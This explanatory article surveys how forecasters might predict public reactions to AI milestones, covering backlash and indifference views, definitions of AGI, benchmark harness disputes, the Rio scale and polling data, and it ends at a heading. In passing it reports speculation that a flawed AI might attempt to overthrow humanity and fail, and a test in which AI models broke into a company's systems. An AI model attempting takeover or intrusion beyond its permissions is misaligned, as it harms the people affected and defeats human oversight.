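# Forecasting social and psychological responses to advanced AI milestones

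## Why reactions to AI milestones are hard to forecast

Forecasting social and psychological responses to advanced AI milestones means estimating what people will feel, believe and do when artificial intelligence reaches a notable level of capability. Possible responses include fear, distress, protest, political opposition, new religious groups, a belief that machines are conscious, and indifference. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds them. Neither term has a definition that everyone accepts, which is one reason people's responses are hard to predict.

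Much of the explicit debate about these responses comes from people who worry about the dangers of AI, largely on the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Several of them hope the public will react in a particular way, which may bias their predictions.

### Arrival, notice and reaction

The sentence "people will panic when AGI arrives" contains three predictions: that a capability will arrive by some date, that people will notice it, and that those who notice will panic rather than welcome it, adapt to it or be indifferent. A forecaster can be right about any one of these and wrong about the others. For example, a laboratory may have a system for months before the public hears of it, or the public may get excited about a system that falls well short of the claims made for it.

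Writers on AI risk debate "warning shots", meaning events that do limited harm and alert people to a larger danger. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* distinguishes whether such an event will occur from whether it will lead to effective action. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that an event will lead to effective action only if people already have a view of the world that lets them make sense of it. Without one, it says, the event usually causes confusion. For example, one person may see a misbehaving chatbot as a sign of a larger danger while another sees a software bug.

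Noticing is also a matter of degree. People may give a pollster an opinion about AI but otherwise never think about it. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* described Americans as more negative about AI than about fracking, at a time when computers and technology as a whole drew under 0.5% of answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem.

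### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster in January wants to predict whether a leap in AI capability will make Americans more worried by the end of the year.

A *milestone* is a stated level of AI capability, or a public event that shows it, whose arrival can be dated. For example, an independent testing body might report by the end of June that an AI system has run a small company for three months without human help. A *reaction* is a measurable change in feeling, belief or behaviour that follows the milestone. In this example, it could be a rise of at least five percentage points from January to December in the share of adults who tell a particular pollster that AI worries them more than it excites them.

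The *baseline* is the level and trend of that share before the milestone. If worry was already rising by four points a year, a five-point increase is weak evidence that the milestone had any effect.

The *resolution criteria* are the written rules for deciding whether the forecast event happened, and based on which source. They would have to specify the testing body, the pollster, the wording of the question, whether 4.6 points rounds up to five, and what happens if the pollster drops the question in October. A forecaster who skips this tedious work can usually find some interpretation of events afterwards that makes the forecast true.

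A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of the reaction if the milestone occurs, beside the probability if it does not. Let these be 30% and 15%, and let the milestone itself have a 40% chance of arriving in time. The overall probability of the rise in worry is then

0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.21.

The 30% has parts of its own. Say there is an even chance that most adults hear about the milestone. If they do, the chance of the rise is 45%; if they do not, it stays at the 15% that would have applied anyway. That gives

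0.50 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.30.

A forecaster who announces "21%" has combined guesses about whether the milestone will arrive, whether people will notice it, and how those who notice will respond. If worry has not risen by December, the forecaster cannot tell from the number alone which guess was wrong.

The gap between 30% and 15% may not be due only to the milestone. A year in which AI can run a company is probably also a year with more layoffs, more advertising and more news coverage of AI, and any of these might change the poll result even without the testing body's report.

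### Growing backlash

Many people expect opposition to AI to keep growing until it becomes a backlash, meaning organised or widespread opposition that sets back AI developers or their projects. By spring 2026, journalists were describing a backlash in progress. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported that a graduation audience booed Gloria Caulfield, a Florida real estate executive, when she called AI "the next Industrial Revolution". The technology newsletter Platformer wrote that early wonder at ChatGPT had turned into anger, anxiety and organised opposition, and cited a May 2026 Gallup survey in which 71% of Americans opposed a data center in their area.

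The grievances Axios listed were lost jobs, higher electricity prices, further gains for the wealthy and damage to the environment. None of these depends on AI reaching a particular level of capability. People can object to a data center's electricity use in their town whether or not the AI it runs is close to AGI. Much of the opposition in 2026 therefore belongs in the baseline, and a forecaster who attributes all later growth in opposition to the next milestone will overestimate the milestone's effect.

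In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that people tend to treat harmful things as evil because moral stigma limits the spread of harm. Stories since *Frankenstein* have already taught people to fear artificial minds, so a trigger only has to connect that fear to something in the news. He named unemployment, sexual uses of AI and violence as likely triggers. He expected unemployment to provoke a backlash within about five to twenty years, and thought lawyers, accountants, journalists and similar professionals might lose work before manual workers did. These professionals are educated and politically engaged, and without jobs they would have time to organise. He expected a non-violent movement to stigmatise AI research heavily enough to slow the field.

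Narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task, can produce all of Miller's triggers. The strongest reaction might therefore come well before AGI, on his account.

Others expect an accident to trigger the response. Trevor Klee, in an entry for the FTX Future Fund's forecasting contest, predicted a highly publicised mishap with an intermediate-level system, followed by public backlash and regulation. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) reasoned that planning to overthrow humanity is far easier than succeeding, so a flawed system might try too early, fail, and frighten governments into cooperating. titotal cautions that the post is "all speculation about tech that doesn't exist yet".

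These predictions warrant caution. A commenter under Miller's essay pointed out that his reasoning about sexual disgust would have implied that the internet and video games would be banned by now, yet both easily survived the stigma they attracted. *Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash* reports that about 69% of 1,106 voters in Miller's Twitter poll gave a strong backlash more than a 20% chance. Miller warned that the sample did not represent any particular population. Even with a perfect sample, nobody could score the probability of a "strong" backlash without first defining "strong".

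Miller also has a stake in the outcome. In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry*, he urged readers to bring about the stigma he had earlier predicted. His prediction could still be right, and advocates sometimes understand a movement better than outsiders do, but his advocacy is a reason to look for forecasts from people who have no preference about the result.

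A better test of Miller's version of the backlash view than an uneventful year or two is whether the triggers he describes lead to a backlash when they occur. If AI visibly destroys a large number of professional jobs, or a scandal of the kind he describes fills the news, and organised opposition stays on its earlier trend, that would be strong evidence against his mechanism. A year or two without such events would be little evidence against it, because his essay looks ahead to 2043. For titotal, the equivalent evidence would be a failed attack by an AI system that becomes widely known but prompts no action.

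Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, gives an earlier date. In *The growing AI backlash* (2026), he recalled predicting about a year earlier that the backlash would be a major factor in the 2028 US presidential election, and judged the prediction on track. It would look wrong if the candidates barely mentioned AI. If they mentioned it now and then, people could disagree about whether it was a "major" factor.

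### A sudden turn

Seth Herd, who came to AI safety from academic research on cognitive biases, thinks that present attitudes, whether hostile or bored, are weak evidence about later ones. Herd had in mind reactions to chatbots up to OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers. These systems could seem impressively intelligent, but they had little capacity to act in the world, did not keep goals from one day to the next, and did nothing when nobody was talking to them. People readily see minds in pets, but they could use a chatbot without fearing it because it did not behave like something with plans.

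Herd argues that people's emotional response to AI may change if systems gain agency, persistence and goals, because they would then resemble the AI of fiction. Herd expects this to happen differently for different groups. Many lay people already find the idea of smarter-than-human machines alarming when someone puts it to them directly, so their beliefs would stay the same but feel more urgent. Many expert doubters, in Herd's view, mainly doubt that such systems are coming soon, and a visible example would remove that doubt. Agents built on language models could have this effect while still incompetent, since they seem uncomfortably human even when they fail.

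Herd thinks attitudes to AI could change suddenly because concern spreads from person to person. Attitudes to COVID changed within weeks in early 2020, after a few people became very concerned and forcefully told others that they should be too, and those people went on to alarm others. If reactions to AI spread the same way, only a small minority has to look closely at the new system. The comparison with an epidemic may not be fair, and Herd claimed only that a sudden shift "seems quite possible", without giving a probability.

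Herd had seen what looked like a small version of the process. Herd's earlier post, *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, dates from when Microsoft's Bing Chat was alarming journalists with hostile replies to users. Herd noted that two public sceptics, Marcus and the *EconTalk* podcast host Russ Roberts, had since become more worried about AI. This is thin evidence, because Herd made no systematic review and two people who discuss ideas for a living may not resemble the public.

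In the same post, Herd fears that AI could split the public as climate change did, which would complicate the prediction. As scientists converged on the view that humans were warming the climate, about half the American public became more sceptical of it. Herd suspects that people reason towards the beliefs their friends reward. A similar split over AI could hide a milestone's large effect in the national average. If one political camp became ten points more worried and an equally large camp became ten points less worried, the average would not change, and the forecaster in the worked example would record no reaction.

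Herd's view would be weakened if attitudes kept drifting at their old pace after it became common knowledge that an AI system plainly pursued its own goals over weeks. It would also be weakened if surveys taken before the milestone accurately predicted who became alarmed afterwards and by how much, because that would mean present attitudes are informative. Unless the milestone is defined in advance, a defender can always reply that the system did not count as reaching it.

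### Continued indifference

In *Daniel Jacobson's Shortform* on LessWrong, Jacobson (2025) asked when large numbers of people will realise what superintelligence could do, and how society will react. Mitchell Porter replied that most people might never form a view about superintelligence.

Porter compared superintelligence to cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine will revive them. In the 1960s Robert Ettinger, one of its pioneers, published *The Prospect of Immortality* and mused about a coming "freezer era". Porter estimated that, some sixty years later, a few thousand people worldwide took the idea seriously and everyone else knew it from science fiction. If superintelligence follows the same course, only a minority will expect it, and the headlines will stay full of wars, celebrity deaths and youth trends until it exists.

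Porter offered this as one option among several and did not commit to it. In the same comment, he could "just barely" imagine a spiritual movement around AI with millions of members, and he saw an opening for demagogues to campaign against the technology. But the option deserves a real probability, because writers who spend their days thinking about AI are poorly placed to imagine how little other people might think about it.

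Jacobson answered that the comparison is unfair because cryonics affects only those who seek it out, whereas the development of superintelligence will change everyone's life in ways that nobody can ignore. This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to have no visible effects, but it is less effective against Porter, whose point concerns ideas. A person who loses a job to software may see it as an ordinary layoff, blame the employer or the government, and never form a belief about machines that surpass humanity. Porter also suspected that any mass opinions that emerged might not fit the categories of the people asking about them, so a poll about "superintelligence" could miss them.

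A growing backlash against AI and continued indifference to it can coexist in the same country in the same month. A town can fight a data center over its electricity bills and give no thought to superintelligence. A forecaster has to say what the predicted feeling is about, because anger at one may be unrelated to interest in the other.

Indifference can also return after a period of attention. If people hear for years that AI may kill everyone but see only useful products and ordinary harms, the warnings may begin to look silly, and the public would then be more jaded about the next milestone than about the last.

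It would be clear evidence against the indifference view if, before any superintelligent system exists, many people named superintelligence unprompted when asked a question like Gallup's about the most important problem. Candidates winning or losing elections over it would be even stronger evidence. Evidence for the view is harder to find, because low salience this year fits Porter's "never" and Herd's sudden turn equally well, since the latter also predicts a quiet public until something changes.

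## Defining the milestone

In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when AGI would arrive. According to a Romanian report on the poll, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The sample is small, but one would expect answers to vary this much when the definition doesn't specify how wide the range of tasks must be or who checks whether a system meets it.

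### Five kinds of definition

A milestone is most useful for forecasting reactions if it has a clear date, ordinary people notice it, and judges with different views of AI would agree that it happened. Common definitions each meet some of these criteria well and others poorly.

| Kind of milestone | Clear date? | Do ordinary people notice? | Do judges agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test score | To the day | Rarely | Mostly, if the rules fix the test set-up |
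| Performance of real work | Only roughly | Slowly, as employers adopt it | Often not |
| A public declaration of AGI | To the day | Probably | On the words, less on their truth |
| A harmful event | Usually | Yes, if it is large | On the damage more than on AI's part in it |
| Public belief that the milestone has passed | To the weeks of a survey | By definition | On the number, for one fixed question |

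A typical test score is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. It is the length of the software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at a set success rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the median expert gave a 50% chance that some model would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, chose 2028, and the median member of the public chose 2037. On 8 May 2026, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anyone can look up that date, but probably few people outside the industry noticed it. Tests also become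 less useful as models improve. METR warned that month, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a forecaster who sets the milestone at 40 hours may be unable to find out whether a model has reached it.

Definitions based on real work are closer to what most people care about. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *My AI Opinions*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, uses a less demanding definition, AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. The median LEAP expert predicted that AGI would arrive in 2050, assuming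 it arrives before 2100. The sixteen-year gap reflects both disagreement about AI and the difference in definitions.

AI progress on real work may also lack a moment that stands out. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgements by experienced workers of how well AI models did over 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The researchers found little sign of sudden jumps. A forecaster can still set a milestone at 90% success, but workplaces will look much the same just before and just after a model reaches it.

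Employers also take time to adopt AI that is already available. Alexander calls this delay the "diffusion gap", the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. If people react to losing work, a forecaster who starts measuring when the capability appears may stop before the reaction begins.

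LEAP counts AGI as having arrived when more than half its panelists agree that it exists. A vote gives a definite answer, but forecasters are then predicting the panelists' judgment. On a related question, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented 23% as the chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. The Institute corrected this after a critique in which titotal seems to have played a large part. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say the world most resembled that scenario. An expert could give that answer while certain that the scenario would lose the vote.

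A declaration of AGI is easy to date and report, but whoever makes it has an interest in the result, and it can come years before or after the capability. It is therefore a poor measure of AI but quite a good trigger for a reaction, since most people who learn of AGI will do so from an announcement. The usual problem is that the announcement is vague. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might open the era of AGI, according to insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Honest judges could disagree about whether such a hint counts as a declaration.

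The definition of a harmful milestone depends mostly on the threshold chosen. *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a GlobeNewswire press release, describes an expert study from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland that counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harms. Deaths can be counted, but people can disagree about which harms are comparable and whether AI caused the harm or merely helped a person who would have done it anyway. A high threshold also misses events that frighten people without doing much damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The break-in fell far below the study's threshold, but insider.gr described the following two months as possibly the period when fears of AI catastrophe entered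 public consciousness.

Public belief seems the most direct measure, because people react to what they think has happened, but existing surveys mostly ask about the future. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedes in 2024 and found that 28.4% expected AI to lead to machines that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, while 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Some respondents may have imagined a superintelligence that could not do manual work, but more likely they pictured different things when answering the two questions.

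Another drawback of using belief as a milestone is that belief is itself a reaction, like some people's belief that AI is already sentient. If the milestone is "half of adults think AGI is here," a forecaster cannot also count widespread belief in AGI among its effects. Belief fits better as the middle step in the earlier worked example, where it measures whether people noticed.

### How wording moves the date

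The best evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Each survey asked about two milestones, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when the same is true of every occupation. For both milestones, AI Impacts asked respondents to ignore aspects of work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work rather than whether anyone uses them.

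An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so the two dates should be close. The table gives the year in which the researchers' combined forecast reached 50% for each milestone. The figures for the latest survey come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) | Gap in years |
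|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts published the 2024 survey in September 2026, but 1,580 researchers answered it in December 2024, so even the newest figures predate nearly two years of AI progress. Portfolio adds that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used to find people to invite.

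Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in the abstract.

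The form of the question affected forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. In 2023, half the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. The combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years for the first group and after 34 years for the second.

These results suggest that many researchers do not have a settled date for AGI in mind. A forecast of unrest "within five years of AGI" would cover the mid-2040s under one wording and the turn of the next century under the other, even though both dates come from the same survey of the same experts.

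Metaculus, a public forecasting site, tries to avoid the problem by listing concrete tests. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass a text-based Turing test, solve puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. Its question on the first "general" AI system requires passing a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, assembling a complicated model car from written instructions, and scoring highly on sets of exam and programming questions. In late July 2026, Metaculus' list of AGI questions showed forecasts of August 2028 for the weaker standard and October 2032 for the stronger one. These criteria are much easier to judge than "every task", but a resolution may still depend on whether a robot assembled a model car correctly,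 which the public seems unlikely to react to.

### A machine passes the Turing test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 judging a machine by whether it could pass for a human in written conversation. If passing any test were to provoke a public reaction, one might expect it to be this one.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party version. An interrogator spent five minutes exchanging messages with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, then said which was the human. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that finds participants for research. Each participant played eight rounds, half of them as interrogator, and after exclusions the analysis covered 1,023 games. The study tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, with GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as comparisons.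 Including ELIZA also tested whether interrogators could spot a weak imitation.

The results depended heavily on the models' instructions. When prompted to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators that it was the human in 73% of games, well above the 50% expected from guessing. LLaMa did so in 56% of games with the same prompt. Without the persona, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. The rate was 23% for ELIZA and 21% for GPT-4o, which also had no persona.

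Whether "AI passed the Turing test" in March 2025 therefore depends on the rules chosen for the test. A stricter definition could require that the model not be given a persona, and without one, the undergraduates identified both systems more often than chance. It could also require more than five minutes of conversation, or interrogators who know what to ask. Most games involved small talk, which was less effective at identifying the AI than saying something strange or telling it to ignore its instructions. A looser definition could put the milestone a year earlier, since Jones and Bergen had already found that interrogators in a simpler two-party test took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time.

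No poll seems to have asked the same question shortly before and after the result, so nobody knows whether it changed public opinion. This lack of data does not prove that the public was indifferent. An annual survey could not have separated the result's effect from that of everything else that happened in AI that year. If someone had predicted in 2020 that an AI passing the Turing test would cause alarm, the milestone would have been fairly well defined, but there would have been no measurement of the reaction to check the prediction against.

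### Two scores in one day

The Astra case had a different problem. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored below 1%. On 3 September, the Foundation reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The scores differed because of the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The lower score came from the Foundation's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. The higher one came from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what information the model has available during a long task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) claimed that the model "saturates" the test, meaning that its score leaves no room for improvement. The Next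 Web disagreed in its headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

Someone comparing Astra with its rivals should use 62.7%, because otherwise the comparison also reflects how much effort each company put into its harness. Someone asking how Astra could help or harm people has reason to prefer 99.9%, since customers will also use the model inside a harness. A forecaster asking whether any AI would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 needed to name the harness, because only one of Astra's two scores passes that threshold.

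Neither number shows that Astra is AGI, despite the name of the test. The Foundation said it was not claiming this, and Gary Marcus disputed the idea within days, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). A perfect score on unfamiliar puzzle environments is strong evidence of one ability that earlier systems lacked. It does not show whether Astra could outperform nine in ten workers in accounting and every other desk job at an affordable price, as LEAP's definition would require.

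### The Rio scale

Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence have a similar problem with announcements, and they built a scoring system for it. Iván Almár and Jill Tarter presented the Rio scale in 2000 to tell the public how excited to be about a reported signal. Forgan, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rio 2.0*, revised it. The score is

R = Q × δ,

where Q, from 0 to 10, is how much the discovery would matter if it were real, and δ is the probability that it is real.

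Q is the sum of points for how close the source is, whether communication is possible, and whether the senders know about humanity. To find δ, a scorer first rates the claim on three questionnaires, each worth up to 10 points. A covers whether the phenomenon really occurs and can be studied, B whether it could be an instrument fault, and C whether it could have a natural or human cause. Then

J = A + B + C − 20 and δ = 10^((J − 10)/2).

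A J of 10 means certainty, and every two points below that divide the probability by ten. For example, take an apparent message addressed to Earth from a star ten light-years away, to which people could reply by the same means. The message gets 2 points for distance, 3 for communication and 2 for awareness, so Q is 7. If J is 8, the chance that the message is real is 10% and R is 0.7. The scale is strict by design, and this is below the score of 1 that it labels "insignificant".

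Real signals have scored lower. *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (2021) gives a suspicious radio signal 6, 8 and 1 on the three questionnaires. The formula then makes J equal to −5, but the published δ of 0.00001 matches a J of 0, so the online calculator apparently treats negative scores as zero. The final R was 0. The paper adds that the scale is not very informative for signals like this one, because it does not distinguish among the many cases that fall between 0 and 1.

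Several of the scale's practices would improve AI announcements. Forgan and colleagues want a score published immediately, revised as data arrive, and checked by at least one team that took no part in the discovery. They also deduct a point, worth roughly a factor of three in confidence, when the people who claim to have found a sign of aliens also predicted that sign. Confidence in an AI result should be reduced similarly when the company that announces it also chose the test and built the harness. The scale's questionnaires also apply fairly well to AI, since a leaked answer key is a kind of instrument fault and hidden human help is a human cause.

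The probability δ is harder to apply to AI milestones. Whether a signal came from aliens is a matter of fact even if nobody ever finds out, but "Astra is AGI" is neither true nor false until someone fixes a definition, and after that most of the uncertainty may disappear. On 3 September, the claim that Astra scored above 90% on the Provider Adapter harness had a δ close to 1, and the same claim about the Standard harness had a δ close to 0. The scale also makes its finest distinctions among claims that are almost certainly false, whereas a claim about a new AI model may easily be 40% or 80% likely to be true. Forgan and colleagues acknowledge that their questionnaire is coarse above 10%.

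Rio also does not quite match what a forecaster of reactions needs, because it rates how excited people ought to be, and they may be much more or less excited than that. Its developers had not calibrated it through wide use, and they found that few journalists knew it. Still, its separation of Q from δ is worth keeping, because a modest result that everyone believes and a momentous claim that almost nobody believes could get the same score but provoke very different reactions.

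### Three questions in place of "AGI arrives"

Forecasters can replace "AGI arrives" with questions that a stranger could resolve. The thresholds and deadlines below are examples.

*Will an AI system score at least 95% on ARC-AGI-3, using the Standard harness, before 1 January 2028?* The only source is the ARC Prize Foundation's published table of verified results on its semi-private tasks, and a score counts from the day it appears there. Scores from the Provider Adapter harness and companies' own figures do not count. A score of 94.9% is not rounded up. If the Foundation corrects a score within 30 days, the corrected figure stands. If it replaces the tasks or retires the harness before any system reaches 95%, the question is void.

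This question is useful for forecasting reactions among people who follow AI closely, including researchers who change their timelines, investors, officials, and the expert doubters who Herd predicts will drop their doubts once they see a capable system. It is a poor choice for predicting national opinion unless the forecaster separately estimates how many people will hear of the result.

*Will more than half of LEAP's responding experts agree, in a survey that closes before 1 January 2036, that AGI exists?* The question uses the definition of AGI that the Forecasting Research Institute used in April and May 2026, including its requirements on occupations, tasks and cost. The Institute's published result determines the answer, and the date that counts is the last day of the survey. At least 100 experts must respond, and "don't know" counts as a response but not as agreement. If the Institute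 changes the definition or stops asking before a majority agrees, the question is void.

This definition suits forecasts of slow reactions tied to work, such as anxiety about jobs, loss of purpose, or support for payments to displaced workers. Because it concerns what AI can do, the forecaster should track these reactions for years after the vote and separately record how much work employers have actually handed over to AI.

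*Will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google state before 1 July 2028 that a system it has released is AGI?* The company must write on its own website, in the present tense, that the named system has reached AGI, using either "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence". Predictions, interviews, social media posts and phrases such as "the AGI era" do not count, so Brockman's hint would not have qualified. The statement's date is the day it is published, and a later retraction does not change the answer. Three judges chosen in advance, none employed by or invested in an AI company, decide unclear cases by majority vote.

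This version suits forecasts of fast public reactions, such as a jump in worry, a protest, a sermon, or a rush of people asking a chatbot whether it is conscious, and it works even if the company is wrong about its system. However, the company picks the day and may pair the statement with a new product or a share sale. A forecaster should note what else is in the announcement, since people may be reacting to that.

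## Measuring the reaction and its starting level

A forecaster can measure a reaction only if someone asks the same question before and after the milestone. The many polls on AI measure different things. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) separates what people think about AI from how they feel about it and what they do. Someone can think AI is harmful, feel calm about it and use it every day. The vast majority of the survey questions in the paper's database concern what people think, so the polls that are easiest to find are often the wrong ones for forecasting panic or protest, which involve feelings and actions.

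### Five layers of reaction

A forecaster also needs to know whether people have noticed the milestone and how much they care about it compared with other things. That makes five layers: awareness, opinion, salience, personal emotion and behaviour.

Awareness is whether people know about AI, or about a particular event. In April 2025 and again in March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked American adults how much they "feel" they know about AI. The share answering "a great deal" or "a good amount" went from 47% to 45%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which covers a yearly survey run with Bentley University, instead reports a rise in the share calling themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable, from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. The main flaw of both measures is that people rate their own knowledge, and someone may feel less knowledgeable after learning how much there is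 to know. Neither measures whether people have heard of a given milestone. To find that out, a pollster has to name the event. Monmouth University did this in January 2023, and 60% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT or similar systems, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022). Pollsters can't write such a question before the event has a name, so there is seldom an earlier result to compare with.

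Opinion is what people believe about AI or want done about it. Gallup asks once a year whether AI does more harm than good. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same core questions from two surveys in one year, in February–March and June–July, each of about 1,300 adults on a panel built by random sampling. Such repetition is fairly rare, and Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of good tracking studies among the field's main gaps. The main flaw of opinion as a measure is that people give up nothing by stating one.

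The usual measure of salience is Gallup's monthly question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The question is open-ended (Gallup, 2026), so people answer in their own words and nothing prompts them to think of AI. But it asks for the top problem, so someone who thinks prices matter slightly more than AI may not mention AI. Someone who answers "jobs" while thinking of AI will probably be counted in an economic category. The polling company YouGov asks about people's most important issue every week (*More Americans are concerned about prices and Secret Service performance*), which makes its poll better for catching a brief reaction.

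Personal emotion is harder to measure. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, seven points more than two years earlier. Fox asks this irregularly, and the answer depends on an interviewer having just raised the subject. In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worry about AI's negative effects "in your daily life". AI Impacts reports that 8% worried nearly all the time or a lot, 21% a fair amount, and 71% only a little or not at all. The first group was still 8% when Rethink Priorities asked again that June. This question is better for forecasting distress, but the published results are old. YouGov tracks how Americans feel every week, but the national mood can change for many reasons besides AI.

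Behaviour includes using AI, avoiding it, marching against it and voting on it. To measure use, the research organisation NORC asked people every three or four months in 2025, "How often do you use AI for personal activities in your everyday life?" Its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily users rose from 14% in April to 21% in November, while those who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. These figures are self-reported, and some people may use AI without recognising it. Use is also weak evidence of approval. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened.

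### Opinion in late 2026

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) published one of the most recent polls in October 2026. It found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, according to Financial Express' *Trump approval hits new low at 26%*, which covers the economic results.

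About three-quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans chose "too fast". In a YouGov (2026) poll from 29 May to 1 June, the gap was five points, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying that AI was advancing too quickly. The parties may have moved apart over the summer, which is the kind of split Herd feared. But different pollsters ran the polls and asked different questions, so this is weak evidence.

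Gallup's series on whether AI does more harm than good covers a longer period. The share of Americans who believe it does was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. In the latest survey, 52% thought AI does equal amounts of each and 9% thought it does more good. Opinion appears to turn sharply against AI if the series starts in 2025, but hardly changes if it starts in 2023. The national figure also doesn't show a real shift among adults under 30, where the share expecting more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

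People can dislike the pace of AI without wanting to end it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States needed it to compete. If a later poll offers only "continue" and "stop", many of these worried people may choose "continue".

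Figures for other countries are older and harder to compare. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a February 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG in which 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary. The share of people confident that the government could regulate AI was 45% in the United Kingdom, 47% in Japan and 49% in the United States, but 60% in Singapore, 70% in India and 86% in China. The question about confidence measures trust in government as much as attitudes to AI, and people in some countries may hesitate to criticise their government to a stranger.

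Dreksler and colleagues also found that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Great Britain. Their review relies mostly on North American and European surveys, and they warn against applying its findings elsewhere. A milestone could alarm Americans and please people in India, and a forecaster who used only American polls could mistake the American reaction for a worldwide one. Forecasts based on American polls should therefore refer to "Americans" rather than "the public".

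### How much AI mattered before the midterms

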